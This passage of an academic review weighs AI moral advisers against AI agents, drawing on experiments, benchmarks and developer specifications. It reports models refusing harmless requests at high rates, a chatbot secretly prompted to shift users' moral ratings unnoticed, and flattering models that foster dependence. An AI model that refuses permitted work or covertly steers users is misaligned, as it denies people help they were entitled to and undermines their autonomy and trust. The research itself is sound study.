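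### Recommendations that come before a decision

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports an experiment on the bridge version of the trolley problem, in which pushing a stranger onto the tracks would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before judging whether this was right, participants read a short transcript that recommended for or against it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl attributed the same advice to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", and either kept or removed the supporting argument. They analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice.

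| Adviser | Argument included | Thought pushing right, after advice to push | Thought pushing right, after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Groups given opposite advice therefore differed by 43 to 59 percentage points, and neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference. Every group received advice, so the figures do not show how far each recommendation moved people.

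Participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the moral adviser's. But those who followed the advice found identical words more plausible when they came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, with the argument included). Krügel and colleagues suspect that people take advice to escape a painful dilemma and look for reasons afterwards. If so, a suggestion to reconsider should influence people less than a recommendation, because it leaves them with the dilemma. But a tired nurse who wants to escape the dilemma may still read the suggestion as a recommendation.

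*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation built on four experiments, reports weaker and more lopsided effects. In the first experiment, 1,168 people, mostly students in Germany, worked through nine dilemmas. Some received two or three sentences of advice on each, with a reason, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. Others received no advice. Deontological advice, which favours keeping to moral rules even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome, raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when attributed to the AI and by 78% when attributed to the human. Utilitarian advice had almost no effect from either source.

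Participants chose the recommended option about 55% of the time with AI advice and 54% with human advice. Wolff picked the recommendation at random, so someone who ignored it would have matched it about half the time, and the average effect was therefore modest. The advice was also phrased cautiously, so it is closer to what a tactful adviser would say than the flat recommendations in the bridge experiment were.

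A robot's moral advice also had little effect on people's honesty in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Wolff cites. Advice that appealed to rules worked slightly better than advice that appealed to virtue or to social roles.

### Recommendations that come after a decision

Wolff's fourth experiment is closer to reappraisal, because participants made a choice before they saw any advice. The 358 participants faced two everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a neighbour, and two about sacrificing one person for several. After each choice they read two sentences recommending one of the options, labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from an earlier participant, and then marked on a slider what they would choose now. When the advice opposed the first choice, 13.1% switched after AI advice and 16.7% after human advice, which is not a reliable difference. Which option the advice favoured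 had more effect than whether it was labelled as AI or human.

| Advice against the first choice | Trials | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 105 | 30% |
| Egoistic | 187 | 11% |
| Deontological | 83 | 20% |
| Utilitarian | 194 | 9% |

The gap between the last two rows comes entirely from the bridge dilemma, where 10 of 31 people switched away from pushing but only 5 of 103 switched to it. In the other sacrificial dilemma, the two kinds of advice were equally effective.

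Comparing those 5 people with the three quarters of participants who approved of pushing in the earlier experiment does not show that deciding first protects people from advice. The two samples came from different countries and read different texts, and utilitarian advice hardly changed the judgments of Wolff's participants even when they received it before deciding.

Wolff also concludes that people who kept their choice moved towards the advice on the slider. I doubt that the data show this. The comparison uses only trials in which the advice opposed the first choice, so everyone who received utilitarian advice had started on the deontological side, and the groups differed before they saw the advice. The study also had no group that decided twice without advice, so some of the switches might have happened without it.

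### Questions without a recommendation

Few experiments have tested the effect of only suggesting that people reconsider a decision. The closest is the paired-case study, in which people saw their own inconsistent answers side by side, but it involved no machine adviser and did not measure whether the answers people changed had been right. The closest test with a machine used a robot that only asks a question.

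In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory where a computer was running an experiment. In one version, a person tells the robot to knock over the computer. Since there are two computers, the robot asks whether it should knock over the one on the left or the right. In the control version, the person asks the robot to inspect the computer, and it asks whether to inspect the one on the left or the right.

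Before and after the video, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer. The ratings rose about one standard deviation more in the first group, a large effect. People also became more likely to think that the robot saw nothing wrong with doing so. The robot had made no recommendation, but its question, "which one?", took for granted that it would knock one over.

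Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the destructive order, rather than the robot's question, may have shifted the ratings, because only the first group heard a person give that order. The question also asked for clarification and did not invite anyone to reconsider. They hoped to later study questions that deliberately imply disapproval, such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?"

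*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) proposes a remedy that bears directly on the objection. When a request is ambiguous, the robot it describes first reasons morally about each possible meaning and then responds accordingly, instead of immediately asking for clarification. To ask only harmless questions, a machine must already have a way of telling which questions are harmless.

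Conversation can also shift moral views without people noticing. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly prompted to shift their ratings, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. Where the chatbot argued for stricter standards, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and reached 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0 two weeks later. The control ratings stayed at 5.4. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

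The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation, but the control ratings were already near the middle and had little room to drift. The chatbot was also told to persuade, which makes it a poor stand-in for an honest adviser. The study is more useful as a warning against checking for steering by asking users whether they felt steered.

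Just noticing a disagreement can unsettle someone. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), researchers asked participants about the moment they realised their moral judgment differed from that of a group or an AI model. One participant wondered whether they had misunderstood the question.

An adviser that never questions its users also steers them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. The researchers had prompted some of the models to flatter users and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one. The flattering models still made people less willing to act for others' benefit and more dependent on AI. Users could ask for a judgment, though, so some replies may have contained verdicts.

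Framing also matters when a language model makes the decision. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that a suggestion influenced the moral answers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 less than an instruction did.

### What steering does to the rule

The earlier calculation applied the rule for suggesting reappraisal, L[pa − (1 − p)b] > c, on the assumption that a review spoils only 5% of right judgments. If the nurse hears "you are wrong" whenever the program suggests another look, b will be much higher. If b rises from 0.05 to 0.3 and the other figures stay the same (p = 0.2, a = 0.5, L = 100, c = 2), the review prevents an expected loss of 10 but causes one of 24. Before subtracting c, the suggestion's net effect changes from a gain of 6 to a loss of 14, and the break-even point is b = 0.125.

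| How the nurse responds | a | b | Gain before cost, at p = 0.2 | Suggest a review only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the suggestion | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.13 |
| Often takes it as a correction | 0.5 | 0.3 | −14 | 0.40 |
| Always reverses his decision | 1 | 1 | −60 | 0.51 |

The last row shows the strongest form of the objection, in which every suggestion reverses the nurse's decision. The program should then make a suggestion only when the nurse is more likely to be wrong than right, which is also the standard for overruling him. So whether advising needs less justification than overruling depends on how users respond, and the designer cannot guarantee that response by choosing milder words. The nurse was wrong in 21% of his disagreements with the fairly unreliable program, so it could still pick out decisions worth a second look, but it would do harm if users responded as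 in the second row.

Wolff's everyday dilemmas give rough values of a and b for real people, if we assume the altruistic choice was right, which Wolff does not claim. On that assumption, opposing advice reversed 31 of 105 wrong choices and 20 of 187 right ones, so a is about 0.3 and b about 0.11. The net gain was 11 right decisions in 292, but it depended on 36% of the first choices being wrong. If only 20% had been wrong, the same advice would have led to a net loss of right decisions. These people had read an explicit recommendation to do the opposite. A suggestion to look again should reverse fewer right judgments, but it may also correct fewer wrong ones.

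### People without fixed values

Liu and colleagues directed their psychological objections at advisers that recommend actions based on a user's own principles, but several of the objections also apply to reappraisal. One is that people have no stable set of moral values for a program to work from. They construct their judgments as they need them, and these judgments vary with time, context and goals. Liu and colleagues regard this variation as a useful way of adapting to new situations, whereas a contrast-case adviser treats it as a possible fault.

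An adviser that only flags inconsistent judgments could still mislead its user. For example, when people assign blame, they consider who caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and how bad it was. When they give praise, they look mainly at the motive. Many people nevertheless believe that praise and blame are, or should be, symmetrical. A program built on that belief would flag ordinary judgments as inconsistent, and a user who shared the belief would needlessly change them.

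Another objection is that deciding whether to take advice is itself a moral judgment, open to the biases the adviser was supposed to correct. People tend to accept what suits their outlook and find fault with the rest, and Liu and colleagues fear that an adviser would become "self-reinforcing cheerleading". The problem would get worse if the program learned from its users' reactions. A nurse who dislikes second conversations with patients could dismiss every reminder about a refusal he had accepted until the program stopped sending them.

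This is hard to reconcile with the charge that advisers steer people, since users who take only the advice they like can't be pushed very far. The bridge experiment suggests that many people are easily swayed, but about 85% of Wolff's participants kept their first choice when advice opposed it. Perhaps people are easily swayed only until they have formed a view. If so, a program that gives advice only after the nurse has decided is less likely to mislead him, but also less likely to help him.

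### Losing the skill, and taking the blame

Liu and colleagues, like Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, worry that people who leave moral deliberation to a machine will lose the skill. A good human mentor steps back as the pupil improves, but nothing prompts an adviser that is always available to do the same. They think a Socratic assistant like Lara and Deckers's might do better, because it makes users do the reasoning.

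A reappraising adviser also leaves the reasoning to the nurse, but it takes over detecting when reasoning is needed. A nurse who relies on its reminders may stop asking whether a calm patient is really calm, and would then be worse off than before on any ward without the program. None of these experiments measured moral skill before and after a period of use, so this worry remains a plausible conjecture for both kinds of adviser.

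Designers might answer all such complaints with a disclaimer that the program only prompts reflection and the user makes the decision. Liu and colleagues agree that the decision is the user's. They recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest, he already has some idea of what the priest will tell him, and he still has to choose whether to listen, so asking for advice does not relieve him of responsibility.

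The designers can be responsible as well as the nurse, because they chose which of his decisions the program would question. A disclaimer is also weak protection in practice. Participants in the bridge experiment knew when their adviser was a chatbot and saw it as having less authority, but its advice influenced them about as much as the moral adviser's did.

Blame may then fall on no one. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, a robot or human assistant advised a repairman on whether to divert a runaway mine train so that it would kill one miner instead of four. When the assistant advised against diverting it, participants' blame averaged 5.3 for the robot and 3.4 for the human on a scale from 0 to 10. But those averages exclude the 38.9% of people in the robot group who rejected the idea that a robot could be to blame.

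Advice can make the person deciding feel less responsible, as it did in the easier dilemmas of Wolff's first experiment. If a nurse feels less responsible because of the advice, and a disclaimer also relieves the designers of responsibility, the patient could have fewer people to complain to.

### Replies, and which of them anyone has tested

Defenders of reappraising advisers can answer that good design limits the steering. The easiest safeguard is to ask for the user's judgment first, which a reappraising adviser does anyway. Wolff cites work by Rebholz and Hütter in which advice influenced people less when it came after their first decision than when it came before. The fourth experiment asked for a judgment first, and most people kept it after receiving the advice, but there was no comparison group that received the advice first. Both the cited work and this experiment tested recommendations,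 not advice without a verdict.

A designer can also have the program question judgments on both sides, prompting the nurse about patients he pressed as well as patients he left alone. None of these studies tested this over a series of decisions. In Wolff's third experiment, people saw conflicting recommendations from an AI and a human at the same time. They based their choices on the content and on what seemed helpful, with no general preference for either source. Effects elsewhere in the dissertation were lopsided, however. If altruistic advice changes three times as many minds as egoistic advice, equal numbers of suggestions will not have equal effects, so the hospital would have to balance the number of decisions changed in each direction.

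Publishing the program's rule for selecting judgments would let patients' groups and ethics committees object to it. This is easiest with a conventional rule-based program, which Whitby notes may be more predictable than other kinds of AI. Publication would probably help the nurse less. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. No one has tested whether publishing a selection rule reduces steering.

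The remaining reply is to measure how often the adviser changes right judgments, which no experiment described here has done. A trial could use refusals on which ethicists agree, record each nurse's first judgment, and then randomly assign the nurses to decide again with no advice, with a suggestion to reconsider, or with a recommendation to do the opposite. Among nurses who started out right, the rate of new mistakes in the group asked to reconsider is b, and the rate in the group given no advice shows how much of b is due to second thoughts alone. If the nurses asked to reconsider behaved like those told to do the opposite, the objection would be right about that adviser. The trial would still understate b somewhat, because ethicists tend to agree on clear cases, and a nurse is probably easier to talk out of a right answer when the case is hard.

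## Can one language model be both adviser and agent?

The advisers and agents described so far are mostly separate machines, or separate parts of one. But a hospital can use the same language model for both jobs. When a nurse asks about a patient who refuses surgery, the model suggests what the nurse might consider. If the hospital then connects the model to its booking system and tells it to process refusals, the model can cancel the patient's operation. The hospital has changed only the model's instructions and the systems it can access.

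### Setting the role by instruction

Unlike GRACE, a language model has no separate moral module. Its developer trains one network, and what that network learns to detect or treat as a reason shapes both its advice and its actions. Instructions set its role as adviser or agent, and a few lines can change its behaviour a good deal.

Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, prompted five models (Kimi-2.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-3) to play four roles. The Socratic role asks probing questions and refuses to give direct answers. The "guardian angel" offers sympathy, the "rational counselor" weighs costs and principles, and the "virtue exemplar" mixes all of these approaches. Each model played each role in six dilemmas, including one in which a pregnant woman's husband wants her to end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome. A researcher described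 the dilemma, raised a doubt, and then asked what the model would choose in the user's place. Coders rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy, neutrality about values, challenge to the user's assumptions and recognition of emotion.

| Role | Average rating | Balance factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.950 | 0.773 | 4.599 |
| Guardian angel | 5.917 | 0.822 | 4.864 |
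| Rational counselor | 4.022 | 0.777 | 3.125 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.639 | 0.951 | 5.363 |

The final score is the average of six ratings, multiplied by a factor that falls as the ratings become more uneven. The Socratic role has the best average but only the third-best final score, because it did well at prompting thought and badly at emotional support. Wu and colleagues conclude that the virtue exemplar is the best assistant overall. A nurse who wants a second look at a decision may not need sympathy from a program, so the unadjusted average is arguably the better guide for him. Neither figure is strong evidence, since the lead researcher alone coded 80% of the transcripts and no real users took part. The ratings describe how the replies read, and nobody measured whether any role improved a person's thinking.

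Using one model for both jobs also weakens the check that an adviser provides. Suppose one copy of a model decides what to do about refusals and a second copy reviews the decisions. Each is wrong in 10% of cases, and every case has two options. If their mistakes were independent, the reviewer would disagree with nine out of ten of the first copy's mistakes. If they shared eight out of ten mistakes, it would disagree with only two. These numbers are illustrative, but two copies of one network are likely to share more mistakes than a nurse and a program do.

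### What verdicts leave out

The hospital would learn little about either role from most tests of models' moral ability. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models on ethics. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared their judgments with a reference standard, such as online workers' answers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions, so no such standard exists for them. They would instead test whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

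Verdict scores are useless for evaluating an adviser that withholds verdicts. The ability closest to reappraisal is recognising that one does not yet know enough to judge, and only 3 of the 69 papers tested it. The papers tested the agent's role little better, because all but 8 asked models to solve problems that a human would face.

*MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark that scores models' reasoning in both roles. Of its 1,000 scenarios, 58.6% cast the model as an adviser and 41.4% as an agent. An adviser might hear from someone whose friend has lovingly cooked an unappealing meal. An agent might be a research system that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another model, GPT-oss-120b,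 checked which criteria each answer met.

The team tested 14 models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and scored the reasoning they produced before answering. On average, that reasoning satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. A Qwen3 model scored highest on weighing, at 65.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.9%. Part of that difference may arise because companies such as Google and OpenAI tend to release only summaries of their models' reasoning, which can omit steps the model took.

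Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32.3% of the helpfulness criteria and GPT-5-mini satisfied 71.1%. The team found that the Claude models tended to analyse a dilemma from a distance and recommend a compromise without giving concrete steps. This habit would make an agent useless, because an agent has to act, but it may not be a fault in an adviser that leaves the judgment to the nurse.

The benchmark's main results pool the two roles, so they cannot show whether a model reasons better when it advises than when it acts. Comparing the two groups of scenarios would not answer this either, because the adviser scenarios are mostly everyday dilemmas and the agent scenarios are high-stakes ones about AI safety. A better-controlled experiment would give a model the same case twice, once as the nurse's question and once as its own decision.

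### How low the scores really are

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. They had models write the criteria, as the experts had done. On 100 cases, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the experts' points. The same models' open-ended answers had scored between 68.2 and 71.9. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. After those criteria were rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

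The MoReBench team's own checks support them to some extent. When experts wrote about 500 words of what they considered high-quality reasoning, it scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1 on the benchmark's formula. A model's 70% is therefore better than it looks.

But the rewritten benchmark is a poor measure. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 88.9. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did the rewriting and the review, and both were among the models that benefited. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is a different task from organising them into a sound answer. A reappraising adviser mostly needs to list considerations, since it only has to raise a point that the nurse has missed. An agent also has to organise them into a sound answer.

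### Noticing what matters without help

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object in *Discerning What Matters* that most test cases spare the model the hardest part of the task, picking out what matters, because a short written dilemma contains little else. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and some lay people analysed 12 cases by listing the morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and naming any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared the analyses two at a time.

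In the first experiment, which used cases from published collections, every model did at least as well as the lay people on all five tasks. For the second, the researchers prepared 12 new cases, removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three models did worse than lay people at picking out the relevant features of these cases. The gap was largest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at −0.35 in log-odds, which means judges would prefer its list to a lay person's about 41% of the time. The figures are about 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 47% for DeepSeek V3.

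The researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case, which favored the humans somewhat. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than lay people. Either their training gave them no advantage on such cases, or the judges, who were also lay people, did not reward it.

When the nurse asks a model for advice, he has already filtered the information it gets. An agent that reads a ward's messages all day has to notice unprompted that a note about a sedative bears on a refusal. The second experiment is therefore more relevant to agents, and also to an adviser that reads the records to decide when to interrupt, because that adviser gets unfiltered information too.

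Newer models may have closed this gap. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of eight models on 1,000 generated cases. Each model listed the relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers had added irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an old chat history. The models often listed a different number of features the second time, but the content stayed much the same. The method needs no human judges, so it is easy to repeat on every new model. However, it only compares a model's two lists with each other, so a model that overlooks the sedative both times passes.

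### Tests of models as moral assistants

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. Its ideal assistant starts from an abstract value, derives what that value requires in the particular case, and checks the consequences of each action against that requirement. In one example, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor to help him die. The assistant derives a precept to uphold life from the value of sanctity, and helping the patient would break that precept. The models had to assess reasoning of this kind and write their own.

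Qwen 2.5-32B had the best combined score, 62.2, and Llama 3.2 1B the worst, 24.5. Models were worse at deriving a precept than at applying one. When Qwen 2.5-32B wrote its own reasoning, it derived a precept successfully in 70% of attempts and applied one successfully in 97%. The researchers graded these attempts with classifiers they had built on another Qwen 2.5 model. The classifiers agreed with human judges only about 75% of the time, so Qwen 2.5-32B's narrow lead over Gemma 3-12B, which scored 61.9, is weak evidence that it is the better model. The researchers left out commercial models and reasoning models, so the test covers none of the systems that most people ask for advice.

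Galatolo and colleagues add that a system need not be an ethical agent to give valid moral advice, because an argument's validity does not depend on its source. This is a strong reason to hold the two roles to different standards, even when one network fills both.

A better-known comparison is between language models and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column for the New York Times. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes two studies. In one, students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online rated the value of advice from GPT-4 and Appiah, and there was no significant difference between the ratings. In the other, which Danica Dillion and colleagues later published in *Scientific Reports* (2025), 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

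Both models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do at least as well. The comparison's weakness is its judges. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that quick readers may not appreciate an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. Philosophers failed to impress lay judges in the experiment by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, which gives his objection some weight. Readers write to Appiah for answers, so his column is a benchmark for advisers that recommend. A program that only asked the nurse to think again would probably have lost badly.

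### Knowing and doing

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. People can have either without the other. An adviser mainly needs the ability, while an agent needs the disposition and, in unfamiliar situations, usually the ability too. A model might rightly tell a nurse to give a frightened patient more time, then cancel the patient's operation that afternoon because it was instructed to clear a backlog. Snoswell and colleagues hold that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, so a model's good scores as an adviser are weak evidence of how it would behave as an agent.

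*ABHBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 in the agent's role, using scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids. A model sees screenshots and dialogue, keeps a memory of the story and chooses what its android does. Li and colleagues also wrote short text dilemmas. When the choice was between one android and one human life, every model saved the human in at least 94% of runs. When a model could shoot another android in exchange for information that would protect people, seven of the 12 usually refused. GPT-4.1 saved the human in 100% of runs in the first case but shot the android in only 5% in the second.

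Li and colleagues see this as inconsistency, but it may be a sensible distinction. Shooting someone because a third party demands it in exchange for information differs from choosing which of two lives to save. The models are harder to defend on the study's other main result. Nine of the 12 chose significantly differently in a text version of a dilemma and in the matching scene from the game. Pictures, memory and storyline all differed between the two versions, so the cause is unclear. The text dilemmas already cast the model as an android, so its choices can shift with the setting even when its role stays the same.

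An agent will also meet situations that nobody trained it for, and Lazar thinks people can trust it there only if its values are coherent. He and two colleagues tested models for coherence by writing 100 statements in seven versions each, with each version clearly more or less worth choosing than the one before. Models then chose between these and 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and GLM 4.5 Base, which has not been trained as an assistant, scored 10%. The models were more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that the character they acquire in training may not carry over far beyond those subjects, though he has not yet tested this.

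### The facsimile problem

A model can produce a convincing moral argument without having reasoned its way to the conclusion. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, suggests a possible cause, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". Alignment training may teach models the phrases of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads people to use them.

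A model might accept a patient's refusal and explain that she understands her condition and is entitled to decide. If that reason produced the verdict, the model should decide differently about a confused patient. Otherwise, nobody can use the explanation to predict what the model will decide about the next patient.

The problem is therefore more serious for an agent. A hospital that lets a model act on thousands of refusals has checked only a few of them and has to infer how the model will handle the rest. According to UAB, the university of co-author Joshua May, Haas and colleagues argue that proof of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Without that proof, the hospital would have to test the model on cases very similar to those it will face and keep a person involved in all other cases.

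A nurse who receives advice can check the reason given for it, whatever process produced that reason. This protects him only if he weighs the reason before following the advice, which people in the bridge experiment with ChatGPT seem not to have done. He has nothing to check when a pattern-matching adviser raises no concern because the case looked unlike its training data.

Haas and colleagues recommend tests that look for disconfirming evidence as well as tests that look for confirming evidence. Henselmans and colleagues attempt the first kind by putting critical questions to nine models, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning should break down when someone challenges its individual steps. But a model that withstands the questions may still have made up its argument after reaching its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the papers in their survey had investigated whether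 a model's justification produced its verdict.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how the companies' models should behave, and each document shapes a model both as adviser and as agent. Lazar describes the rules behind ChatGPT as an elaborate content moderation policy, and thinks Anthropic relies much more on open-ended moral reasoning. He asked both companies' models to help him find forum posts by people who wanted to get around unjust rules. OpenAI's Codex simply refused. Claude was reluctant but explained why, and Lazar was able to reassure it.

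Lazar then tested this more systematically with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, in a study published in 2026. They wrote harmless requests for help evading unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, along with requests that a model ought to refuse. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok helped with the harmless requests but also with many harmful ones. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing between the two. Lazar blames the Model Spec for the GPT result, but the study compared finished models, so it cannot isolate the effect of one document.

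Refusals matter for the division between adviser and agent because they are verdicts in practice. Suppose the nurse asks for help drafting a request to let a dying patient's sister visit after hours. A model that refuses has judged that the rule should stand and has acted on that judgment, although the nurse came to it only for advice. An adviser that gave no verdicts might ask him what the rule protects and whether anything on the ward that night depends on it. Claude's response to Lazar fell in between, since Claude formed a judgment but gave its reasons and let him answer them.

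OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, after that study, so the results may not hold for its newer models. The revised document is based on five values, including human agency, and treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value, and their instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what that is. This resembles Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial adviser, which would work from the user's principles within filters set by experts. A nurse who asks either system what to do can therefore expect a verdict, which an adviser that only suggests reappraisal would not give.

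Anthropic's approach, as Lazar describes it, relies on giving a model something like a stable moral character. That suits an agent, which cannot ask for instructions about everything, but a model's own moral outlook will tend to shape its advice too. Lazar worries that as models become more powerful, a demanding moral outlook would alarm everyone who did not share it. He would rather have such models follow something like public reason, the principle that the powerful should justify their actions in terms that the people subject to their power cannot reasonably reject.

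On the ward, public reason would let a model cite the patient's understanding of her condition but not a religious doctrine about the sanctity of life. It limits the reasons a model can give for a verdict without ruling out any verdict. An agent needs a rule like this because it decides something for the patient whether it cancels the operation or leaves it booked.
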